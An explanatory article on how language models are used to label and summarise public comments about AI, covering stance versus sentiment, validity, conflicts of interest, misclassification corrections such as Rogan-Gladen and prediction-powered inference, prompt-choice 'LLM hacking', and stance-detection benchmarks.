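# Using AI systems to monitor public opinion about AI

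## How AI systems are used to measure opinion about AI

Public opinion about artificial intelligence (AI) includes what people think of the technology, the companies that sell it and the rules governments might set for it. Pollsters study it with questionnaires, ministries with public consultations, and academics with interviews or large collections of social media posts. Many of them now use large language models for part of this work. These models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to process and produce language by training on vast amounts of text. Canada's industry ministry, ISED, used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the public's answers about the country's next AI strategy, according to its *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). Anthropic has used its own model to interview people about AI.

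In these cases, the AI industry makes the tools used to measure what the public thinks of it. This raises the question of whether the results are accurate and, separately, whether the people who produce them have a stake in what they show.

### Four uses

The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the professional body for American pollsters, set up a task force to work out where AI is used in a survey. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) distinguish several roles for AI, including labeller, briefer, interviewer and respondent. They rank using AI to collect data as riskier than using it to analyse data that people have already supplied.

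Labelling is the most familiar of these jobs. Suppose a transport ministry asks about driverless buses and receives 40,000 written answers. A model marks each answer as for or against the buses, or files it under headings such as "safety" and "drivers' jobs". The UK's Department for Transport, which developed a tool of this kind with the Alan Turing Institute, calls the filing task thematic analysis, in which a person or model extracts a set of themes from the answers and then assigns each answer the themes that apply to it.

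A model can also condense many texts into one. A parliamentary committee with 900 long submissions on AI and copyright might ask for a two-page brief and read in it that "most authors want payment when companies train on their books". The committee can't tell from that sentence how many authors wrote this, or whether those who disagreed had a good point. Some designers therefore link the output to the source texts. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for European Union consultations that attaches a word-for-word quotation to every topic it extracts.

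An AI interviewer asks open questions and, unlike a fixed questionnaire, bases its follow-ups on the replies. If a nurse writes that AI "makes the notes faster", it might ask, "What do you do with the time you save?" *Can AI interview?* (2026) traces the appeal of this method to a trade-off that the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld identified in 1944 between the reach of surveys and the depth of interviews. Another model often analyzes the transcripts. In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same workflow to analyze 1,058 chatbot-led interviews and millions of Reddit posts.

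Simulation differs from the other methods because no member of the public takes part. A researcher instructs a model to answer as a simulated respondent, such as a 58-year-old lorry driver from Ohio who did not go to college, and asks whether the government should license AI developers. The researcher repeats this with a thousand other characters and reports the share who say yes. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) credits the most influential early version to Argyle and colleagues, who in 2023 gave OpenAI's GPT-3 detailed backstories from real survey respondents and called the method "silicon sampling". A forecaster can also ask a model directly what share of Americans will tell next month's pollsters that they want stricter AI laws. Rothschild and colleagues see serious risks in using synthetic answers for anything other than pilot work, pretesting and clearly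 labelled exploration.

### Why governments and researchers want these tools

One reason to use AI systems is the volume of responses to public consultations. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the UK government's Incubator for AI, reports that the government runs around 600 consultations a year, that some draw more than 100,000 responses, and that civil servants spend hundreds of thousands of hours analyzing them. Consult is the Incubator's tool for finding themes in responses. In the United States, *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes how federal agencies that propose a rule must invite comments and then process them, often on short timelines and with few staff.

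Consult took about two hours and £240 to group more than 50,000 responses for a review of the water industry, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, according to government figures reported by Horton (2025). The government was reporting on its own product, but even if its figures are far off, Consult would still be much faster than weeks of manual sorting. By July 2026, more teams wanted Consult than the government could serve, and the government was planning a full rollout across departments for 2027, according to the tool's official page, *Consult* (2026).

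Researchers also use AI systems because they can classify text in many languages. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of tweets about ChatGPT, used a GPT model partly because older methods of sorting text struggled with several languages at once. Few research teams can hire people who read all the languages involved.

Human coders are also an imperfect standard. They tire, miss irony, interpret the same category differently and have their own opinions about AI. When Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) built the dataset for *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, they had at least eight people judge each tweet and set aside those on which fewer than 60% agreed. The Incubator for AI scores Consult against human reviewers, but it acknowledges that a reviewer's label isn't necessarily correct, so it also measures how much two reviewers differ. Disagreement between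 reviewers is the sensible benchmark for a ministry, because its alternative to a model is a team of people with a codebook.

### One comment, several answers

Suppose a ministry asks an open question about AI, and someone replies, "AI helps me at work, but these companies need a regulator." The reply enters a classification pipeline, the sequence of cleaning, prompts, models, categories and human checks that turns texts into labels. Cleaning removes blank and duplicate entries but keeps this one. The labels it then receives depend on what the designers chose to ask about each reply.

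The designers might ask for sentiment, which is whether the tone of a text is positive or negative, whatever its target. The first half of the comment is warm and the second half critical, so "mixed" is a fair label, or "neutral" if the designers left out a mixed option. They might instead ask for stance, which is whether the text is for, against or neutral towards a target that the designers must name. They might also ask for themes, which are the subjects or arguments analysts use to group comments.

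| Question | Reasonable label |
|---|---|
| What is the tone? (sentiment) | Mixed |
| Is the writer for or against AI? (stance) | For, by inference from "helps me at work" |
| Is the writer for or against regulating AI companies? (stance) | For |
| What subjects come up? (theme) | Productivity at work; oversight of companies |

All four labels are defensible. A minister who sees only the second row would count a supporter of AI, while a campaigner who sees only the third would count a supporter of controls on it. The results become misleading when someone reports one row under another's title, for example by publishing a chart of sentiment as "public support for AI".

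A comment can be negative in tone but supportive in stance. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary". The stance label also depends on how the target is worded. In an example from Mohammad and colleagues, a tweet defending the rights of pregnant women is labelled "favour" if the target is the legalisation of abortion and "against" if the target is the pro-life movement. Similarly, the comment about a regulator changes from "for" to "against" if the target becomes "letting AI companies police themselves". Readers can therefore learn little from a headline figure such as "58% against" unless they know the exact target.

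The comment also gives no clue to what its writer thinks of AI in schools. Mohammad and colleagues insist that missing evidence of a stance isn't evidence of neutrality, and they told their annotators to choose "neutral" only where the tweet gave some sign of neutrality. A pipeline that offers only "for", "against" and "neutral" will tend to label texts with no evident stance as neutral, so its results show a more moderate public than the texts support. The writer's general politics isn't a reliable guide to the missing stance either. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) separates ideology, a stable and overarching system of views, from stance, which is one person's position on one target. Someone committed to free markets, for example, may still want a regulator for AI.

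A different weakness of themes is that they can hide which side respondents took. Consult proposes a list of themes from the responses, the policy team edits and approves the list, and a model then assigns one or more of the approved themes to each response. If the team merged "need for a regulator" and "too much red tape" into a single theme called "governance", a comment asking for a regulator would be counted with one from a business owner who wants no new rules. The count for "governance" would rise by two, and a reader of the dashboard couldn't tell whether either person wanted more regulation or less.

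### Validity and coverage

Validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to capture. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework from political science in which researchers turn a broad idea into an explicit definition before they build the instrument, which may be a classifier, a set of instructions for annotators or a scoring rule. "Support for AI", for example, could mean using a chatbot, trusting the company behind it or wanting the state to fund more data centres, and many people do the first without the other two. A model that detects favourable remarks about chatbots very accurately is still a poor measure of trust in companies, and a better model would not fix this because the fault lies in the definition.

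Wallach and colleagues add that an instrument validated in one context needs to be re-examined before it is used in another. Good results on comments about cosmetic procedures or water companies don't show that a pipeline will work on comments about AI.

*TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) catalogues the errors that arise when researchers infer opinion from online behaviour, and shows how easily they can measure something other than the opinion they meant to study. A survey can ask people whether they approve of the way a president is handling the job. A researcher using tweets has to treat positive mentions of the president as approval, although some of them are about the president's private life. Similarly, someone who praises a chatbot's limericks doesn't necessarily approve of the company that made it.

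Their catalogue also covers errors of representation, which concern who is in the data. Coverage error arises when some of the public had no chance of being included. A study of Reddit posts leaves out everyone who has no Reddit account, and may count some automated accounts as people. Self-selection is a further problem, because account holders decide whether to write about AI. Even if every post were labelled correctly, the result would describe only the people who post. Reweighting by age or sex helps only to the extent that people who post resemble people of the same age and sex who don't.

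Representational validity, the newest of these terms, is used by Najera and colleagues for whether a model's themes preserve the diversity of arguments in a body of comments, without merging or fragmenting them. For example, in 300 comments about AI and work, most writers might fear redundancy while eleven argue that junior staff will never learn the trade if AI does the junior tasks. The single theme "employment concerns" would fit all 300 comments but hide the one argument that officials may not have heard before. Measuring accuracy on stance would not reveal the loss, because all 300 writers could share the same negative stance.

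### Biased instruments and interested users

An instrument is biased when its errors run systematically in one direction, whatever the motives of the person using it. A university researcher with no financial stake in AI would still overstate enthusiasm if their classifier mistook sarcasm about chatbots ("great, another robot to ignore my complaint") for praise.

A conflict of interest is something a person or institution has. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, defines it as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest. In opinion research, the primary interest is a true account of what people think. Secondary interests might include sales, the prospect of lighter regulation or, for a ministry that has promised to promote AI, the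 wish to look popular. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest has influenced anybody, so identifying one is not a criticism of anyone's character.

A user with a stake in the results can mislead people even with an accurate classifier. A company could classify answers to ten questions and publish only the three results that flatter its products. Comparing the classifier's labels with human labels would not reveal this selection, because every published figure is accurate. The comparison would help when a researcher's classifier misreads sarcasm, a problem that a declaration of financial interests would not reveal.

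People with a declared conflict of interest sometimes ask to be judged by their results instead of their finances. The National Academies reply that many people affected by a professional's decisions can't judge whether those decisions are valid, and that those who can may be able to only after the damage is done. This seems at least as true of a summary of 60,000 comments, because hardly anyone will reread the comments.

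### Why AI is a special subject

When a language model sorts complaints about AI, its maker has a stake in the results that it would not obviously have if the complaints were about water companies.

The model's training text included a great deal about AI, such as news reports, marketing, science fiction, warnings from researchers and arguments on forums. Its maker then trained it further to respond in particular ways, which can include how it writes about AI, its own abilities and the company. Rothschild and colleagues note that choices about training, tuning and prompts shape a system's pattern of errors and bias on any topic. The maker may also gain or lose from the result, because it sells the product under discussion and could be subject to the rules. For example, *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* used one of OpenAI's GPT models to measure attitudes to ChatGPT, an OpenAI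 product. A government is in a similar position when it consults on AI policy and uses, in the words of Digital Watch's *Canada turns to AI to parse feedback on federal AI strategy consultation*, "the very technology it seeks to govern".

These grounds for suspicion fall well short of a finding. There appear to be few direct tests of whether models misread texts about AI in AI's favour, and the direction of any bias is hard to predict. A model might overestimate worry about AI because its training text is full of alarm, or because its maker trained it to speak carefully about AI's dangers. Commercial interests also vary. A company that sells itself on safety may benefit from evidence that the public is frightened, and any company may benefit from evidence that the public dislikes its rivals. A model's readings could therefore be biased towards its maker without being biased towards AI, or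 the reverse, so a test for one bias can easily miss the other.

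## How classification errors change the reported share of opinion

Two kinds of mistake affect a published percentage. A model can miss a view that a comment expresses, or it can find the view in a comment that doesn't express it. The effect on the percentage depends on how many of each the model makes, whether the cause is how its maker trained it or its inability to recognise sarcasm. If the two are equally numerous, they cancel out and the percentage is right. Usually they aren't, and then even a model that labels nine comments in ten correctly can produce a badly wrong percentage.

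### From the true share to the reported share

Medical researchers have the same problem with diagnostic tests, and their terms apply here. Sensitivity is the share of texts the model labels as expressing a view, among those that do express it. Specificity is the share it labels as not expressing the view, among those that do not.

Suppose a ministry receives 10,000 comments about AI, and 6,000 of them express worry. A model with a sensitivity of 0.85 identifies 5,100 of those and misses 900. Its specificity is 0.95, so it also mislabels 200 of the other 4,000 as worried. The ministry therefore reports that 5,300 comments, or 53%, express worry, when the true share is 60%.

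Let p be the true share, q the reported share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Then:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

The reported share of an opinion is the share of comments that the model correctly identifies as expressing it plus the share that are false alarms. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for medical tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to labels from language models.

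Classification errors distort the reported share of rare views most. Suppose 500 of 10,000 writers (5%) want to ban AI outright, and the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90. It correctly labels 450 of the 500 people who want a ban, but it also mislabels 950 of the other 9,500 as wanting one. The reported share is 14%, almost three times the true share, and about two thirds of the comments labeled "ban AI" come from people who didn't ask for a ban.

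Errors of this size occur in practice. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model found signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 UK police incident logs. After the researchers adjusted for mistakes found by human reviewers, the estimate fell to 5.0%. Similarly, an uncorrected monitor of opinion about AI would tend to overstate the size of small groups, such as people who want a ban or people who want no rules at all, and understate large majorities. At the error rates in the worried-comments example, the two kinds of mistake cancel out only when the true share is 25%.

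An accuracy figure doesn't show whether a reported share is too high or too low. The model labels 89% of comments correctly in the example about worry and 90% in the example about a ban, but it understates the first share by 7 points and overstates the second by 9. Readers can't correct a published share using only an overall success rate, such as the 90% that Canada reported for its AI consultation. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), which used language models to monitor attitudes to homelessness, reports how often the model and human coders agree, and also compares the shares they find. It makes this comparison because city officials want to know whether a monitor overstates hostility.

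### False trends after a model update

Suppose the ministry repeats its consultation a year later and 60% of the writers are still worried, but the model's supplier has released an update with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90. The reported share rises from 53% to 61%. Newspapers could report an eight-point rise in worry about AI although nobody has changed their mind. The new model is more accurate than the old one, so a team that checked only its accuracy would approve the update.

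| Example | True share | Sensitivity | Specificity | Labels correct | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about AI | 60% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 89% | 53% |
| Wants a ban | 5% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 90% | 14% |
| Worried, after the update | 60% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 93% | 61% |

A model's labels for the same items can change over time, sometimes without notice. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of how well models detect false citations, ran two Anthropic models in May and September 2026 with the same model names, prompts and settings. One gave the same label on both dates for 90% of entries, and the other for only 75%. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) compared Google's Gemini before and after an update on twelve classification tasks. Three correct answers became wrong and three wrong ones became correct, so overall accuracy stayed the same. Neither study measured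 opinion, and changes in individual labels can cancel out in a total. But both show that an unchanged model name or accuracy score is poor evidence that a model still labels items the same way.

The texts being classified can also change. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) estimated how much writing comes from language models. Standard detectors, trained on older human writing, increasingly misclassified recent human writing as machine text. Their estimate of the rise in AI use was more than three times that of a method that adapts to newer writing. Vocabulary about AI also changes quickly, so a classifier tested on comments from 2023 could misclassify those from 2026 even if the classifier itself had not changed.

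Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has dealt with this in a system that uses language models to estimate every day how often users see prohibited content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The company keeps the model version the same where it can and continues to send random items to human reviewers. When the figure jumps, staff rerun the labelling on the same items and have experts check the items that most affect it before they accept the change as real. A ministry could similarly have the new model relabel last year's comments. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that researchers can keep running a known version of a model if its developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine its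 behaviour. With a closed model, they depend on the developer to keep the old version available.

### Reversing the formula

If the error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true share:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. It gives (0.53 − 0.05) / 0.80, or 60%, for the worried comments and (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 5%, for the ban.

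The correction needs a model that does better than chance. If Se and Sp sum to 1, the model is equally likely to mark comments that express the view and comments that don't, and the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable as the denominator gets small. The formula can also give impossible answers. If a model marks 4% of comments and analysts believe its specificity is 0.95, the corrected share is below zero, so either the assumed rates are wrong for those comments or chance has distorted the sample.

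Analysts rarely know the exact error rates because they have to estimate them from texts or patients with known labels. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no infections to a rate well above the original figure. Most of this uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, which is based on only 32 people without HIV.

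Differential error, which is more frequent for one group than for another, does more damage because the corrected figures can look precise. Suppose half the comments come from teenagers and half from pensioners, and 60% of each group is worried. The specificity is 0.95 for both groups, but the sensitivity is 0.95 for pensioners and only 0.75 for teenagers, because the model misclassifies their irony. The reported shares are 59% for pensioners and 47% for teenagers. If an analyst applies the average sensitivity of 0.85 to both groups, the corrected shares are 67.5% and 52.5%. The correction widens a false gap from 12 points to 15, although the overall figure is correct at 60%. Estimating the error rates separately for each group solves this problem but requires more human labels.

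Old error rates cause the same problem in comparisons over time. If the ministry applies last year's rates to the updated model's 61%, the corrected share is 70%. This increases the false rise from eight points to ten, and readers may trust it more because the figure has been statistically corrected.

### Correcting the total with a sample of human labels

A simpler method corrects the model's overall share without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The ministry draws a validation sample, a random set of comments that both people and the model label. It then subtracts the model's share in that sample from the human share and adds the difference to the model's share for all comments.

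In a typical sample of 500 from the worried comments, people would mark 300 as worried. The model would miss 45 of these and wrongly mark 10 others, so it would count 265, or 53%. That is 35 fewer than people would mark, or 7 percentage points, and adding those points to 53% gives 60%.

Using the model improves precision because it rarely disagrees with the human labellers. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(variance / sample size). For human labels alone, the variance is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, so 500 labels give a margin of ±4.3 points. For the difference between human and machine labels, the variance is 0.11 − 0.07² ≈ 0.105, because the two disagree on 11% of comments and the average difference is 0.07. This gives a margin of ±2.8 points, provided the model has labelled so many comments that chance hardly affects its own share. Without the model, the ministry would need about 1,140 human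 labels to get the same precision. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to the same 500 labels gives about ±3.4 points.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) generalises this method to medians, regressions and other statistics. The method needs no assumption about how the model works or how accurate it is. In the basic version, however, the labelled and unlabelled texts must be random samples from the same population, and the model must be independent of the human labels used for the correction. If a team keeps rewriting its instructions to the model until the model's labels match the human labels on those 500 comments, it breaks the second condition. The model will then seem more accurate on those comments than it is on the rest, and the correction will probably be too small.

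For rare views, the basic method can be worse than ignoring the model. In the ban example, 500 human labels alone have a margin of ±1.9 points, while the correction gives ±2.7 because the model's false alarms add more noise than information. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refined version that multiplies the model's labels by a weight, both in the overall share and in the correction. With the best weight for this example, about 0.3, the margin falls to ±1.7, which is only 0.2 points better than using the human labels alone, even though the model labelled 10,000 comments.

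In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) applied the basic correction to 17.7 million German tweets. A model sorted the tweets by whether they attacked an opponent as an enemy, criticised one or did neither, and the researchers labelled 1,000 of them themselves. Treating the model's labels as correct would have given a margin of error of about ±0.02 percentage points for the share of hostile tweets. Including the model's errors made it ±2.5 points, more than a hundred times as wide. Having the model classify more comments therefore does not reduce the uncertainty caused by its labelling errors.

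They also corrected each political camp separately. For left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, no correction exceeded 4 percentage points. For accounts they couldn't assign to either camp, the share of tweets containing criticism rose from 10.8% to 20.1%, whereas the correction for all tweets would have added only 4.3 points. Their monthly trend is less secure because they used the same 1,000 labels to correct every month from 2021 to 2023, so they had to assume that the model's errors stayed constant.

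*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) introduces a related method, design-based supervised learning, which lets analysts check some kinds of text more often than others. Analysts first predict a label for every text, using the model's label and anything else they know about the text. Where a person has also labelled the text, they subtract the prediction from the human label, divide the difference by the probability of choosing that text for checking, and add the result to the prediction. If they check one in 100 comments from individuals and one in ten from trade unions, an error in an individual's comment counts 100 times and an error in a union's counts ten times. They can then use the corrected values to estimate an overall share or to test, for example, whether union members are more worried than managers.

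The method mainly requires that analysts know each text's probability of selection and that this probability is never zero. Officials who check only the comments that look odd can't use the method, since they don't know those probabilities. The texts must also be available from the start, so a team that monitors a live stream has to keep drawing new samples. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) tested the method on long-term trends by setting the sampling probabilities separately for each decade.

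Egami and colleagues tried the method on existing datasets with 100 human labels each. In a dataset about misinformation, the model labelled 77.6% of texts correctly, but the uncorrected share was wrong by 9 percentage points on average, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 0.6% of trials. The correction removed the bias and reduced the typical error to 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for human labels alone. In a dataset about toxic language, where the model was right only 56.6% of the time, the typical error was 4.9 points after correction and 5.0 for human labels alone, so adding the model's labels neither harmed the estimate nor improved it much.

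Labels from newer models still need human checking. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) used GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and a DeepSeek model to estimate the share of misinformation in a set of headlines. Its method lets analysts check the estimate as often as they like and stop once it is precise enough. It needed 616 human labels to produce an interval ten percentage points wide, while the best competing method needed 742. An ordinary sample of about 380 human labels would give the same width, but only if the analysts fixed the sample size in advance.

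### How the choice of model and prompt changes the conclusion

Analysts must also choose a model and write a prompt, and several options may seem equally reasonable. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often these choices lead to a wrong conclusion. The title is a play on "p-hacking", the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce.

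The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, including stance detection and the classification of party manifestos. They used 18 models and a total of 199 prompts to produce 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as "Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones", first with the human labels and then with each set of machine labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the machine labels showed a significant difference that the human labels didn't, showed no significant difference where the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

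By this measure, the risk of a wrong conclusion was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best model, found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed or reversed it in 36% of cases. Neither good model accuracy nor high agreement among the human coders guaranteed a correct conclusion.

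The results for deliberate manipulation were worse. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. A manipulator could hide real differences in 98.1% of cases and reverse them in 68.3%. These figures are high partly because there were around 90 combinations to choose from for each task, but even with only the seven best models, a manipulator could produce false differences in 69.7% of cases. A company that wanted to show that users of its chatbot worry less about AI than other people could try several reasonable prompts and publish only the result that showed this, and readers could not tell from the published result.

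Baumann and colleagues also tested remedies. With 100 human labels alone, the rate of false differences was around 10%, compared with 30% to 38% when they mixed human and machine labels without correction. Design-based supervised learning and a similar method also reduced false differences, but they raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. With 1,000 human labels, using them alone worked best overall. These results are less favourable to correction than those of Egami and colleagues, probably because detecting a difference between groups is harder than estimating an overall share.

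The 2025 study used models that are now old, included no tasks about attitudes to AI, and treated the human labels as correct. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) question that last assumption in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. In their study, 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and three doctoral students labelled texts from 14 political science studies using identical instructions. Except for one older model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The models also disagreed most on the texts that divided the students, and clearer instructions increased agreement. Some apparent model errors are therefore due to ambiguity in the text or the category.

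That is good news about individual labels, but totals and comparisons can still be wrong. If two coders disagree on 10% of comments, their errors can cancel out, but a model with the same rate of disagreement can skew the total if its errors all go in the same direction. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found a milder version of this problem when it used several models to rescore essays from an education experiment. The teaching programme appeared to work whichever model scored the essays, but the estimated benefit varied substantially.

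The choice of prompt can change the reported share. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a model from the French company Mistral classified 37.1% of texts as opposed to abortion with a prompt that emphasised safety, and 53.9% with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Human coders classified 67.5% that way. Comparing the two prompts would have shown a researcher that the result was unstable, but averaging them would still have given a share more than 20 points below the human figure. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that rearranging the clauses of a prompt shifted results by 8 to 28 points compared with other wordings of the same instruction.

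Researchers usually guard against p-hacking by preregistering, or publishing their plan before they see the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this protection is weak when anyone can privately run an existing model before filing the plan. It proposes that researchers preregister an analysis that uses a model not yet released. This would limit selective reporting, though the new model could still be biased.

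### What no correction repairs

All these methods estimate what human coders would have found if they had read every comment, so they do not correct for self-selection. If 43% of the public is worried, and worried people are twice as likely as others to answer a consultation, 60% of the comments will express worry.

Correcting for classification errors also doesn't remove bias caused by a question's wording. If a ministry asks, "What should we do about the dangers of AI?", most answers will mention dangers, including those from people who rarely think about them. Human coders and the model will both label these answers as worried, so the validation sample won't reveal the bias.

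Errors in the human labels are harder to notice because everything else is checked against those labels. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on accurate human labels, which aren't always available. If 60% of comments express worry, but coders miss one in ten of those because they mistake dry understatement for indifference, the corrected share will settle at 54%. Adding more labels from the same coders will narrow the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to 60%.

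## Tests of how well language models detect stance

Researchers measure labelling errors with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of texts that people have labelled. In a stance benchmark, each text is paired with a named target, and people label the text as for the target, against it or neither. Researchers give a model the text and the target but not the label, then count how often its answer matches the human label.

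Mohammad and colleagues labelled the tweets in SemEval-2016, the best-known early benchmark. Its test set, which researchers still use, contains 1,249 English tweets about five social and political targets.

A simple percentage of correct answers can flatter a bad model. Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues (2026), in *StanceEval 2026*, describe an Arabic competition that included tweets about a switch to three school terms. About 70% of those tweets opposed the change, so a program that answered "against" every time would be right 70% of the time without reading anything. Most benchmarks therefore use the F1 score, which researchers calculate separately for each label:

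F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For the label "against", TP is the number of texts that the model correctly marks as against, FP is the number it wrongly marks as against, and FN is the number of opposing texts it misses. The program that always answers "against" gets an F1 score of 0.82 for "against" and 0 for "for", an average of 0.41. SemEval-2016 and the Arabic competition rank systems by the average for these two labels. Macro-F1, which is more common, also includes the score for "neither".

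### Scores of recent models

In *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, Li, Ning and colleagues (September 2026) tested several commercial models on 3,006 pairs of English texts and targets. GPT-5.6 had a macro-F1 of 0.78 and Claude Sonnet 5 had 0.75. A far smaller model that the researchers trained on the benchmark's own examples scored 0.80. They ran GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so these may not be their best possible scores.

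The tests also included 2,584 Chinese conversations, in which a reply such as "exactly" makes sense only with the earlier messages. GPT-5.6 scored 0.74 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.72, but cheaper models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had nearly matched Claude on the English texts, fell to 0.57 and 0.53. Jev, a low-cost model built for choosing between fixed options, confused "for" with "against" 373 times, compared with 35 times for GPT-5.6. Such reversals distort a measure of opinion most, because each one moves a text from one side to the other.

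GPT-5.6 also scored higher on the Chinese conversations when the target was a noun phrase (0.78) than when it was a full claim (0.71). Stance toward "AI regulation" may likewise be easier to detect than stance toward "governments should license AI developers", though the second is closer to what a ministry wants to know.

Scores vary even more between subjects. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection*, a 2025 survey of the field, reports a score of 0.90 for GPT-4 on a climate dataset and 0.53 for a language model on a vaccine dataset. These results give little reason to assume that a model that scores well on one topic will also score well on AI.

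In the Arabic competition, the best systems scored 0.90 on tweets about women driving and 0.94 on tweets about electric cars and school terms, averaged over the "for" and "against" labels. The organisers also tested models without adapting them, and the best of these, an older model from Alibaba, scored about 0.74 and 0.75. Systems did worse on women driving even though their training examples included the related subject of women's empowerment. Albalawi and colleagues suggest that opponents of the school reform were blunt, while the debate about driving was full of sarcasm, religious argument and conditional support, but their test could not separate these causes. Many comments on AI policy are also conditional ("fine, if someone checks it"), so the score on women driving may be the better guide to how well systems would classify them.

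### Tone mistaken for stance

People who oppose something often use angry words, so a model can do fairly well on many texts by judging their tone. It fails when a text's tone doesn't match its stance. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) measured this reliance on tone on SemEval-2016 and two other benchmarks by comparing a model's results on texts with different sentiment. *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) describes it as one of two main biases of language models in this task, along with a bias towards particular targets.

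*PolitiSky24* (2025), a dataset of political posts from the social network Bluesky, shows a typical error, in which models tended to find support where a user had only reported good news about the target or mentioned it among positive words. A model making this error could count "OpenAI's new model passes the bar exam" as support for OpenAI.

None of these studies tested how mistaking tone for stance affects measures of concern about AI, but the effect would presumably depend on the target. If the target is AI itself, a model that makes this mistake would classify gloomy but supportive comments as opposition and overstate concern. If the target is AI regulation, the model could classify a frightened comment that asks for strict rules as opposition to those rules and understate concern.

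*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to state the moral and label the sentiment of each of 8,924 English-language news articles about AI. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from China, India and the Middle East to have a cautionary moral. Adjusting for sentiment reduced the gap to 5.0 points. North American papers were also more negative about other subjects. An estimated 33% of articles about AI were negative, compared with 41% of articles in a comparison group. A monitoring system that treats negative coverage as concern about AI would therefore partly measure how negative North American newspapers are in general. However, the same two models produced both the morals and the sentiment labels, so some of the overlap between them could come from the models rather than the articles.

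### Guesses based on the target or the politics

A model may have learned from its training text that people usually dislike a certain politician or policy, and it can rely on that association when a comment is unclear. To measure this bias, *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* calculated the share of supportive, opposing and neutral texts that a model correctly identified for each target, and compared these shares with the model's shares across all targets. If a model finds 80% of supportive texts overall but only 60% of those supporting nuclear power, it may be biased towards labelling texts on that subject as opposed. Models with more of this bias usually had lower stance detection scores.

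Differences between targets persist in newer models. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), GPT-5.4 mini and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B both had a macro-F1 of 0.81 on political documents. Precision, the share of labels that are correct, ranged from 85% for documents about expanding environmental protection to 69% for law and order. Some of this gap may be because people write less clearly about law and order, so it is weaker evidence of guessing than a difference found by keeping the text the same and changing the target.

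Nobody seems to have run that test with AI as the target, so this bias could make concern about AI look either larger or smaller than it is.

Errors can also lean to one political side. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models judge the ideological stance of news articles about elections (4,232 articles), immigration, race, abortion and LGBT issues, then tested whether their mistakes leaned one way. If a model has no lean, its mistakes should fall about equally on both sides. A 65 to 35 split in 100 mistakes, for example, would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The four models made different kinds of mistakes, with Qwen and Gemini differing most, so a lean found in one model can't be assumed in another.

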